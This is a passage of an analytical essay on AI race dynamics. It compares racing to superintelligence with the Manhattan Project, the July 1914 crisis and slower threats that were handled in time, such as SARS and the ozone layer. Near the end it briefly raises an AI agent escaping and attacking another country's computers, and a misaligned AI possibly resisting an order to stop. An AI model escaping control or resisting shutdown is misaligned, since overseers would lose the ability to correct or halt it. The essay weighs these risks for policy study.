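Many of the scientists were refugees from fascism who feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. They had good reason to worry, since German scientists had discovered fission and a large part of a leading Berlin institute had been working on uranium since the spring of 1940. But the German programme had foundered by mid-1942 without getting beyond the laboratory, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes. Germany had effectively dropped out of the race before Groves took charge that September and the 34-month American crash programme began. The Americans had little reliable intelligence about the German programme until late in the war.

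In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, which showed that Germany was nowhere near making an atomic bomb.

Starting the race was still a reasonable decision in 1942. Nobody could rule out that Hitler would have the only atomic bombs, and even a small chance of that justified a great deal of effort. The Americans' delay in investigating the German programme is harder to defend. The Alsos mission did not begin work in Europe until the end of 1943, when the largest American plants were already under construction. Better intelligence would have cost almost nothing by comparison, although it might not have changed the decision to continue.

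### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left in December 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project for that reason. In a 1985 essay, he recalled asking his colleagues why they stayed. The most common answer was that they wanted to see whether the bomb would work and thought they could debate its use afterwards. Some expected it to save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers.

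Germany surrendered in May 1945. Klare (2025) points out in *The Nation* that the leaders of Los Alamos sped up after the original reason for the bomb had disappeared. The war with Japan gave them a new reason. Brian Potter thinks officials also feared having spent unprecedented sums on something that did not help win the war, according to a summary of his engineering history in The Diff's *Longreads Open Thread 145*.

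In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before using it on a city. Their paper, the Franck Report, warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race and that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years. A panel of four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, answered that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

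The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, so the Franck Report was right about how long the lead would last. The American effort had helped to create this rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies then supplied much of the bomb's design. After Hiroshima Stalin gave the programme the highest priority, and the United States, which had wrongly believed it was racing Germany, now had a real competitor.

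Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds the scientists' reasons "eerily similar" to the arguments of today's AI developers. He concludes that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will almost certainly build it. One wartime project is not enough to support such a confident prediction, and its secrecy is an important difference from AI development. Secrecy kept the bomb's critics from reaching the public, and the Army made Rotblat promise not to tell colleagues why he was leaving. By contrast, AI researchers have signed a public letter asking for preparations to slow down, and Jacob Coxon publicly explained why he resigned from Anthropic. Public dissent may not stop AI development, but its effect on the bomb project was never tested in 1945.

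### Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, Wright's department later posted that AI was the next Manhattan Project and that the United States would win.

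Supporters of such a project want democracies to reach superintelligence first and use their lead to protect themselves from authoritarian states. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the belief that superintelligence would be powerful enough to do this also makes the plan dangerous, because it gives rivals a reason to strike early, like the declining country in the earlier example. The more powerful the technology, the worse a loss of control would be, and a race leaves less time to prevent one.

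*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also argues against an American crash programme, on the ground that China would try to stop it. An AI project needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to damage. The paper therefore predicts a standoff, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would face sabotage, starting with cyberattacks and possibly escalating to strikes on data centres. Hatz compares this standoff to nuclear deterrence.

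The history of the bomb offers some support for this. In 1943 Norwegian commandos and then American bombers attacked the plant in Norway that supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactor experiments. Germany never attacked the American plants because they were secret and out of reach, but an AI project could not count on either protection. However, the attacks in Norway took place during a world war. A government at peace might hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres, or might not realise in time that it needed to.

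A race can also begin with a mistake about the other side. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme would repeat the mistake of overestimating Germany's bomb programme, and announcing it publicly could persuade China to start racing. The parallel is imperfect because China already has strong AI companies, whereas Germany never got a reactor to work. Both governments could also overestimate each other for years, because AI capability is hard to measure, as Rendall and colleagues note.

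The historian Timothy Garton Ash fears that even an "AI Hiroshima", a disaster large enough to shock the world, would not bring people together to control the technology. He blames competition for profit among companies and for power between the United States and China. History partly supports his view, since the great powers failed to agree on international control of nuclear weapons even after Hiroshima.

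### Private money and comforting stories

In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that the AI race is not a new Manhattan Project. The bomb was a government project, while AI depends on private fortunes, risky bonds and what he calls "jerry-rigged financial engineering". He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

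The figures support him. In its peak year the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of US output. Tooze cites an estimate that puts spending on AI infrastructure at an average of 3.6 percent a year, nine times as much, and investors can lose that money. Private firms also worked on the bomb, but on very different terms. DuPont accepted a profit of one dollar because it did not want to be seen as making money from the war.

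In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme of AI for science, and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the two differ in the same way. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* points out that the government owned the bomb and built it in a war that Congress had declared. The Genesis Mission relies on private partners in peacetime, on commercial terms that officials had not yet settled.

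A dangerous project can be hard to stop even when the government funds it. By Tooze's own account, ending the Manhattan Project would not have harmed the economy, yet the government carried on after the project's original purpose had gone. Officials who feared an investigation into wasted money behaved much as executives do when they fear their shareholders. Private finance probably makes a project harder to stop, but a government takeover of AI would not necessarily make stopping easy.

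Investors also did not stop OpenAI from postponing its share sale or Anthropic from delaying its next model. A company can keep selling its existing models while it delays a new one, so a slower pace need not leave its data centres idle. A pause of a year or more would be much harder for investors to accept, because the value of these companies depends on models they haven't built yet.

Tooze also thinks that historical comparisons console people, because they begin with uncertainty and end with a story that turned out all right, such as a nuclear arms race that the great powers managed. He writes that people talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. His point fits the official American slogans well, which treat 1945 as a victory and leave out the arms race that followed.

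Other uses of the project as an analogy are less reassuring. Six weeks before Tooze's essay, Garton Ash put Hiroshima in his title and reached a conclusion that offered no comfort. Tallarita used the same history to argue that people will build superintelligence even though it may destroy them. Gibbons uses the nuclear comparison to warn about concentrated power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Groves's project moved quickly partly because so few people had a say in it, and anyone who wants to copy its speed for AI would have to decide who could order the person in charge to stop.

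## Commitments that close off options: the July crisis of 1914

A point of no return is the moment after which nobody can prevent an outcome by the means available. For example, a pilot can still stop a take-off at low speed and lose only half an hour. Above a certain speed, the rest of the runway is too short to stop on, and the plane has to leave the ground even if an engine fails.

People who dread the consequences of turning back often say they have no choice when they still have one. On 30 July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told fellow ministers that events were out of control and the stone had started to roll. But Germany had not yet begun to mobilise its army, and its government still had several ways to prevent a general war.

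### How precautions add up

In 1914, mobilisation meant calling up reservists and sending them by rail to the frontier. Governments did this because an army that had not mobilised could not defend its country.

Alliances turned this precaution into a threat. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and France with Russia, so German generals expected to fight on two fronts. They planned to send most of the army through Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east before Russia could assemble its full army over long distances with few railways. Russian generals wanted to start mobilising early because their army was slow. If they started ten days before Germany, Germany would have about 32 days to defeat France instead of 42.

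Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make another state less safe, and the other state responds in kind. Each step can also remove an alternative, so governments can lose all their alternatives without anyone deciding to give them all up. A government that promises to support an ally can no longer refuse to help without losing the ally, and one that sets a deadline leaves less time for talks.

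### From the assassination to the ultimatum

On 28 June Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Serbian officers had helped to arm him. Austria-Hungary could demand an investigation, ask the other powers to pressure Serbia, or attack at once while Europe sympathised with it. Most of its leaders wanted war, but Russia might defend Serbia, so they consulted Germany first.

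On 5 July Kaiser Wilhelm II told the Austrian ambassador that Austria-Hungary could count on Germany's full support, even if Russia intervened. Bethmann Hollweg confirmed this the next day. Historians call the promise a blank cheque because Germany attached no conditions. It could have asked to approve the demands on Serbia, or promised support only if Russia attacked first. After 6 July Germany could still withdraw the promise, but only by letting down its one dependable ally.

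Austria-Hungary then waited 17 days. The Hungarian prime minister opposed war until the middle of the month, many soldiers were on leave for the harvest, and ministers wanted the French president to finish a visit to Russia first. The delay lost Austria-Hungary much of Europe's sympathy. It also gave Russia, France and Britain time to propose a joint inquiry or warn Austria-Hungary off, but they knew little of its plans.

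On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept ten demands, which Austro-Hungarian ministers had written expecting Serbia to refuse. Serbia could accept them all, reject them, or accept some and appeal to the other powers. On 25 July it accepted most of them, some with qualifications, but refused to let Austrian officials take part in a criminal inquiry on Serbian soil. Austria-Hungary could have treated this reply as a basis for talks, but its envoy broke off relations and left Belgrade within the hour.

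### From Serbia's reply to Russian mobilisation

On 26 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed a conference of Britain, France, Germany and Italy, but Germany declined. On 28 July the Kaiser, just back from a cruise, read Serbia's reply and decided that it removed every reason for war. He suggested that Austrian troops occupy Belgrade, which lay on the border, and stop there while the powers negotiated.

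Bethmann Hollweg sent a weakened version of this proposal to Vienna that evening. By then Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia. Its army needed about two more weeks before it could invade, but the foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, wanted to forestall mediation. A halt in Belgrade could still have kept the other powers out.

On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II of Russia could wait, mobilise only the districts facing Austria-Hungary, or mobilise the whole army. His generals warned that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a general one if they needed it later. He approved general mobilisation, then cancelled it that evening after a telegram from his relative the Kaiser, and ordered the partial one instead. The army obeyed, but the next afternoon his foreign minister persuaded him to order general mobilisation again, and this time he did not cancel it.

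Meanwhile, Germany was giving its ally contradictory advice. Before dawn on 30 July Bethmann Hollweg, who had just learned that Britain would probably fight, urged Austria-Hungary to accept mediation. Later that day Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, urged it to mobilise against Russia at once. The conflicting messages led Berchtold to ask who was in charge in Berlin.

### The last five days

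On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising and asked France whether it would stay neutral. Russia could have halted its trains, and Germany could have mobilised and waited behind its borders if its generals had prepared for that. Russia did not comply, and on 1 August Germany mobilised and declared war on it.

That afternoon a telegram from the German ambassador in London suggested that Britain would keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that the result would be an armed mob without supplies. In 1913 the general staff had stopped updating its plan for a mainly eastern deployment. The Kaiser still ordered a halt to the advance into Luxembourg. Late that night it became clear that the ambassador had misunderstood, and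 the Kaiser let Moltke go ahead.

Moltke may have been wrong about the trains. The general who ran the army's railway division later wrote a book arguing that he could have moved four of the seven armies to the eastern front by 15 August. If so, Moltke mistook a very difficult move for an impossible one, and the Kaiser had no second plan to check Moltke's judgment against.

Germany declared war on France on 3 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August. Britain, which had joined other powers in guaranteeing Belgium's neutrality in 1839, could have protested and stayed out. Instead, it told Germany to withdraw and declared war that night, 37 days after the assassination.

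Until 1 August, any one of several governments could have prevented a general war by accepting a humiliation or a serious military risk. The point of no return probably came between then and the attack on Belgium, later than most of the people involved believed.

### Why nobody stopped

In 1984 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera blamed the war on what he called the cult of the offensive. European leaders believed that attackers would win quickly, although machine guns and trenches favoured defenders. If attack is easy, a few days' head start can decide a war, and a neighbour that is growing stronger becomes a mortal danger. This explains well why generals in Russia and Germany pressed to mobilise without delay in the last days of July. But railway timetables did not force Germany to promise Austria-Hungary unconditional support on 5 July, and Austria-Hungary declared war before it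 was able to fight.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in 1990 that civilian leaders knew mobilisation would lead to war, although accounts of the crisis often say they didn't. When France and Russia were negotiating their alliance in 1892, a French general told Tsar Alexander III that mobilisation amounted to a declaration of war. Nicholas hesitated in 1914 because he understood this, and Bethmann Hollweg wanted Russia to mobilise first so that it would take the blame.

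Trachtenberg argues convincingly that leaders understood the general danger of mobilising, but they knew less about the details. Bethmann Hollweg seems to have learned only at the end of July that the German plan involved seizing the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilising. Other armies could mobilise and wait, but Germany's plan left almost no time between mobilisation and attack.

In 1961, the German historian Fritz Fischer put the main responsibility for the war on his own country. He argued that Germany's leaders encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia and knowingly risked war with Russia and France. He later argued that they had been preparing for such a war since 1912. The blank cheque and Germany's refusal of Grey's conference support the claim that they risked war. Bethmann Hollweg's attempt to restrain Austria-Hungary on 30 July makes it less likely that they had long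 been preparing for one, though he may only have objected to fighting Britain as well.

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility more widely. Serbian officers armed the assassins, Russia began military preparations early, France encouraged Russia, and Britain did not make clear what it would do. Clark's account helps explain why each government expected another to back down. But the governments that contributed to the war were not all equally responsible, and Germany and Austria-Hungary had the earliest and easiest chances to stop.

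Jack Levy asked what each government wanted and what limited its choices. He compared four possible outcomes: a negotiated settlement, a war confined to Austria-Hungary and Serbia, a continental war, and a world war that included Britain. In his analysis, no great power wanted the world war, but German leaders preferred a local war to a settlement and expected Britain to stay neutral.

Invented figures can illustrate how much that expectation mattered. Suppose Germany values a settlement at 0, a local war at 30, a continental war at −10 and a world war that includes Britain at −100. German leaders think a war in Serbia has a 70 percent chance of staying local, a 20 percent chance of becoming continental and a 10 percent chance of becoming a world war. Backing Austria-Hungary then has an expected value of 21 − 2 − 10 = 9, which is better than a settlement. If Britain is certain to join any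 wider war, the expected value falls to 21 − 30 = −9.

Levy's approach fits the sequence of events best. It explains why Germany took the risk early in July and why Bethmann Hollweg changed course after Grey's warning. The military plans that Van Evera emphasised explain why the change came too late to work.

### What investors saw

Investors had money at stake, so they had good reason to look for signs of war. Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, used bond prices and comment in the financial press to measure how investors reacted to political events. Politics moved the London bond market, then the largest financial market in the world, much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. Ferguson's best explanation was that national bond markets had become more separate, but this could not explain why London investors were so slow to see the danger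 in 1914.

The financial press did not consider the possibility of war until 22 July, according to History News Network, more than three weeks after the assassination and the day before the ultimatum. Investors then tried to sell all at once. The Bank of England raised its interest rate from 3 percent to 10 percent between 30 July and 1 August. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July and did not reopen until January.

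Steady prices imply that investors thought war unlikely. If a general war would cut the price of a bond by 25 percent, a 4 percent chance of war should lower the price by 1 percent, and a 40 percent chance by 10 percent. The rush to sell makes it hard to believe that investors had kept calm because they thought war would do bonds little harm.

Investors had some excuse for not expecting a general war, since the Balkan crises of 1908 and 1912 had ended without one and Austria-Hungary had kept its plans secret. In *Earning from History?*, Ferguson (2008) also notes that close economic links between countries had not prevented the war. The bond market is therefore good evidence that the public was surprised, but weak evidence of what leaders knew. Calm markets would also be weak evidence that AI was under control, especially if only a few companies knew the most important facts.

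### When nobody wants to stop alone

AI developers could be in a similar position even if they would all prefer a slower pace. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause. The table shows the value of each outcome to the first company.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 10 | 0 |
| Company continues | 7 | 4 |

Both companies do best if both pause. But a company that pauses alone gets nothing, so it should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 57 percent likely to do the same (the point at which 10*q* equals 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that the rival pauses). Public promises to pause can help by raising each company's estimate of that chance.

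Suppose that continuing while the rival pauses is worth 12 instead of 7, because the winner takes the whole market. Continuing is then better whatever the rival does, and trust no longer helps. An agreement that inspectors could check, with a penalty worth 5 for breaking it, would reduce that payoff to 7.

How much people expect the winner to gain therefore matters a great deal. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" A leader who believes this will see little value in a pause, unless he also believes the winner could lose control of its AI. In that case, winning is worth much less than 12.

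The companies' pledges and short delays in 2026 show that some developers will slow down a little while their rivals continue. They can slow down less if Chinese companies are catching up, and neither they nor the US government can make Chinese companies stop.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington on 24 September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman had suggested that the two leaders could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, but few people expected one. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported nine days before the meeting that both governments had already rejected the idea. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering".

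Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser whom Forlini quotes, thought Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of the most advanced models. But the two countries had not agreed on which models to test, how to test them or what role governments should have. Another analyst, George Chen, expected the two countries to discuss how to keep AI from people who might attack banks or critical infrastructure.

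The result was close to these modest expectations. The two sides agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that the governments agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises. The summit left competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

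*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share methods of testing AI in a dialogue there. After the meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

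These agreements would have helped only partly in 1914. People made every important decision that July. The Kaiser and the Tsar had a direct channel, but their telegrams delayed Russia's general mobilisation by only one day because neither man had a settlement to offer. A hotline could still prevent a misunderstanding like the one over the ambassador's telegram from London. It could also help if an AI agent escaped from one country and attacked computers in the other, since the victim might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

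The dispute over computer chips illustrates the security dilemma. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent describes the American lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chen told Forlini that Xi resents American attempts to contain China's progress and sees AI as a rare chance to change the balance of power. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expected the restrictions to strain relations.

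The same suspicion affects proposals to slow down. Amodei asked for a speed limit for both the United States and China, but also wanted the United States to keep refusing to sell China advanced chips. A professor at the University of Hong Kong called this a self-serving attempt to keep a shrinking lead. The Kaiser's proposal for a halt in Belgrade had a similar weakness, since it would have left Austrian troops in Serbia's capital. A pause is easier to accept if it doesn't lock in one side's advantage, but the leading side then has less reason to propose it. A race can continue even if both governments are wrong about each other, as the American race against a failed German bomb programme showed.

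### Westad's comparison with 1914

The historian Odd Arne Westad thinks the whole international situation resembles the years before 1914. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is 2026 the New 1914?*, he describes intense globalisation that is collapsing because the countries that gained most from it have turned against it as others catch up. He also finds new powers, growing nationalism and international terrorism in both periods. He rejects the comparison with 1939 because the world has not recently come through a world war and a global depression.

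These broad similarities would mean little without a mechanism. Westad describes one in a second discussion, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*. Some leaders in 1914 began to think that if war was unavoidable, it was better to fight now than later. German generals expected Russia's growing army to be too strong for them within a few years. The declining country in Fearon's model fights for the same reason.

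Westad's main lesson is to end small conflicts before they spread. Few Europeans thought in June that the assassination mattered outside the Balkans. For AI, this would mean settling disputes between governments over a single cyberattack or a stolen model before either side makes public threats it would be embarrassed to withdraw.

He also warns that friendship between leaders may not outweigh the differences between their countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. The Kaiser and the Tsar were friendly enough to sign their telegrams "Willy" and "Nicky", but their countries still went to war in 1914.

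The comparison is weaker because fewer major powers are involved in AI. Five great powers with interlocking alliances went to war in 1914, while the most advanced AI comes mainly from the United States and China. Two governments have fewer promises to third parties to keep. Both also have nuclear weapons, so neither can believe, as some people did in 1914, that a war would be short and glorious.

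### Armies and AI systems

In 1914, the danger to each government came from other countries' armies. A government that stopped mobilising alone became easier to defeat and gained nothing unless its enemy stopped too. With loss of control, part of the danger comes from a developer's own system. A company that stops training a model it distrusts removes that risk at once, even if its rivals continue, so it has a reason to stop alone that governments in 1914 did not have.

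AI companies also have more time. A day's delay mattered to the German plan, whereas a company that pauses training can save its work and resume later. It may lose customers and part of its lead, but it can still turn back. A company cannot undo publishing a model's weights, however, because it cannot recall the copies.

The armies of 1914 obeyed their governments. The Tsar stopped a general mobilisation with a telephone call, and German troops on the Luxembourg border received an order to halt. The July crisis can help explain why people might not order an AI system to stop, or might do so too late, but it provides no evidence about how a misaligned AI would respond.

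Even for the human part of the problem, people have to be able to carry out an order to stop. The Kaiser asked for an eastern deployment that his staff had stopped preparing the year before. A government would be in much the same position if its only choices were to shut down every AI agent in its hospitals or leave them all running. It could prepare other choices in advance, such as suspending one company's agents or disconnecting one region at a time.

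## Slow threats that were met in time

Four of the five crises that people usually compare with AI ended badly. Threats that people dealt with in time are less famous because nothing terrible happened. This selection bias means that anyone who studies only famous disasters will keep finding ignored warnings, even if people heed most warnings.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was, makes ignored warnings look even worse. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 percent. Those he told that the British had won read the same facts and put it at 57 percent. For the same reason, someone who knows that Hitler took Prague will probably be too hard on those who doubted he would.

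### SARS in 2003

SARS first infected people in southern China in November 2002. The provincial government told Beijing about the outbreak on 8 February 2003, according to *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*. The WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March, 116 days after the first known case. It knew of 55 patients then, and a month later there were about 3,000. On 5 July, 115 days after the alert, the WHO announced that every known chain of infection had ended. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases* gives a final count of 8,096 cases and 774 deaths.

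The alert seems to have made a large difference. Hong Kong, Hanoi, Singapore, Toronto and mainland China had cases before the alert, and hospital staff there took no precautions because they did not know a new disease was spreading. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) reports that every place except Taiwan whose first cases arrived after the alert stopped the virus at once or after a few infections.

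The WHO could respond quickly because it already had a network of laboratories and outbreak teams, some of which were working in Vietnam and Hong Kong before the alert, as *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* describes. The virus also happened to be easy to control with old methods. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) worked out when isolating patients is enough to control an outbreak in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*. If each patient infects *R* others on average, and a share *θ* of those infections happens before symptoms appear, then isolating everyone perfectly at the first symptom leaves *R* × *θ* new infections per patient. The outbreak shrinks if that number is below 1.

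"Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable" estimated that less than 11 percent of SARS transmission came from people without symptoms, including those who had yet to develop them. If each patient would otherwise infect three others, isolating every patient as soon as symptoms appeared would leave at most 0.33 new infections per patient. The paper put the share for pandemic influenza at 30 to 50 percent. At 40 percent, a flu that was otherwise as contagious would still produce 1.2 new infections per patient under the same isolation policy, so the outbreak would keep growing.

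SARS killed almost one in ten people known to have caught it. The WHO attributes the outbreak's decline to control measures rather than to any weakening of the virus.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were harming the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Governments did not agree on limits until September 1987.

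For part of that time the danger seemed to be shrinking. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, and by 1984 it had cut that estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third, a loss none of the forecasts had predicted.

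Two months before that report, 28 countries had met to conclude the Vienna Convention, which did not limit CFCs but gave the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) the power to begin negotiating limits, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. Negotiators therefore produced the Montreal Protocol only 28 months after the discovery. It also helped that a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and that the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits in 1986.

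The first version of the treaty aimed only to halve the use of CFCs, which would not have saved the ozone layer. But governments kept strengthening it, and by 2010 every member had phased out CFCs, as UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* records.

The threat was at least as large as people had feared. In 2009 NASA scientists simulated a world in which CFC use had kept growing, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. Instead, the WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, because its drafters assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western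 and colleagues, 2026) finds that these leaks are slowing the recovery.

### The year 2000 repairs and Long-Term Capital Management

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Some programmers had known this since the 1970s, and the consultant Peter de Jager publicised it in 1993. Unusually, everybody knew exactly when the trouble would come. Each organisation could also repair its own programs without waiting for anyone else to agree. Americans spent roughly $100 billion on the work, and only scattered failures occurred when the date arrived.

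Some of the fear was exaggerated. Italy and Russia had prepared much less and also had little trouble, although they depended less on computers and benefited from software that other people had already fixed. Nobody knows how much of the $100 billion was necessary.

Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, began 1998 with about $125 billion of borrowed money and less than $5 billion of its own. On 17 August Russia defaulted on its debts. Frightened investors sold the kinds of securities the fund owned, and within weeks it had lost most of its capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York called the fund's main lenders together, and 14 of them agreed on 23 September to put about $3.6 billion into the fund.

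The rescue came 37 days after the Russian default, the same length of time as the July crisis of 1914. The bankers had an easier problem than the governments of 1914 because they could all meet in one room, stood to lose an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion between them if the fund collapsed, and did not have to fear military attack from one another.

It is still uncertain whether a collapse would have spread. A group led by Warren Buffett had offered to buy the fund the same day, so it might have survived without the lenders' money. The rescue left the underlying weakness in place. In 2000 Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation, and in 2008 officials were trying to work out what would happen if Lehman Brothers defaulted on its derivatives.

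### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one from 1918, which had killed more than half a million Americans. Tests suggested that the new virus had infected up to 230 soldiers, 13 of whom had fallen ill. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country and asked Congress for $135 million.

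Vaccination began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December, after about 45 million people had received the vaccine. Some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The programme caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or around 450 in total. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix.

Making the vaccine was still a sensible decision. If there was a 2 percent chance of a pandemic in which the vaccine would have saved 100,000 people, the programme's expected benefit was 2,000 lives saved, at $67,500 each. Using the vaccine before anyone had found a case outside the base is harder to defend. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the government's advisory committee, had asked what evidence would persuade officials to store the vaccine instead, and got no clear answer. Richard Neustadt, who studied the affair for the government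 with Harvey Fineberg, later called this "Alexander's question".

The head of the CDC lost his job over the false alarm, which gave his successors a reason to wait for certainty. The suspension also interrupted the vaccination of elderly people against ordinary flu, because their vaccine also covered swine flu. By the time a different swine flu spread in 2009, American officials had learned to decide separately whether to make a vaccine and whether to use it. Only about a quarter of Americans took the 2009 vaccine, but distrust left over from 1976 may have had little to do with that, since most cases were mild and supplies came late.

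### What a fair count would include

An assessment of how people handle slow threats needs all four kinds of case.

| Group | Examples | What leaving it out would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Warned and acted | SARS, the ozone layer, Taiwan and South Korea in 2020 | How often people respond in time |
| Warned and failed to act | The financial crisis, Britain and the United States in early 2020 | How often they don't |
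| False alarms | Swine flu in 1976 | What it costs to act on every warning |
| Disasters without warning | AIDS, which spread for decades before doctors noticed it in 1981 | How many disasters a faster response could not have prevented |

It can be hard to tell whether a case belongs in this section, because a disaster that people prevented looks the same afterwards as one that was never coming. The year 2000 computer repairs probably prevented some failures and guarded against others that would never have happened. This section also includes only successes, so estimating the success rate would require a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew how they turned out.

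### Whether people sleepwalk into disaster

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can foresee. One reason is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Another is that people confuse predictions of what will happen with warnings of what will happen unless somebody acts. A prediction of disaster can also alarm people enough that they prevent it.

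Schubert thought people were more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster if it came too fast, was hard to observe or did not worry voters, if conflict or free-riding prevented cooperation, or if the technical problem was harder than it first seemed. He listed general AI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. One commenter on his argument offered the First World War, the *Titanic* and the crash of 2008 as counterexamples.

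COVID-19 was a partial test. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020) collects forecasts from that spring that were too gloomy. On 1 March Wei Dai expected 190 million to 760 million deaths, while later estimates of excess deaths range from about 19 million to 36 million. British government advisers doubted that people would obey a strict lockdown, but more complied than they expected. The post concludes that people react strongly to immediate danger even after planning badly. It adds that the same late reaction would have stopped a virus whose carriers each infected 1.5 to 2 others, but would have been hopeless against one whose carriers each infected 8.

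Matthew Barnett, who had disputed Krakovna's use of the pandemic, applied Schubert's point to AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). He predicted broad safety regulation and gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that, before 2035, the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models. He cited, among other signs, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Barnett was right that people would pay attention, but his forecast about regulation is still far from fulfilled, since the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

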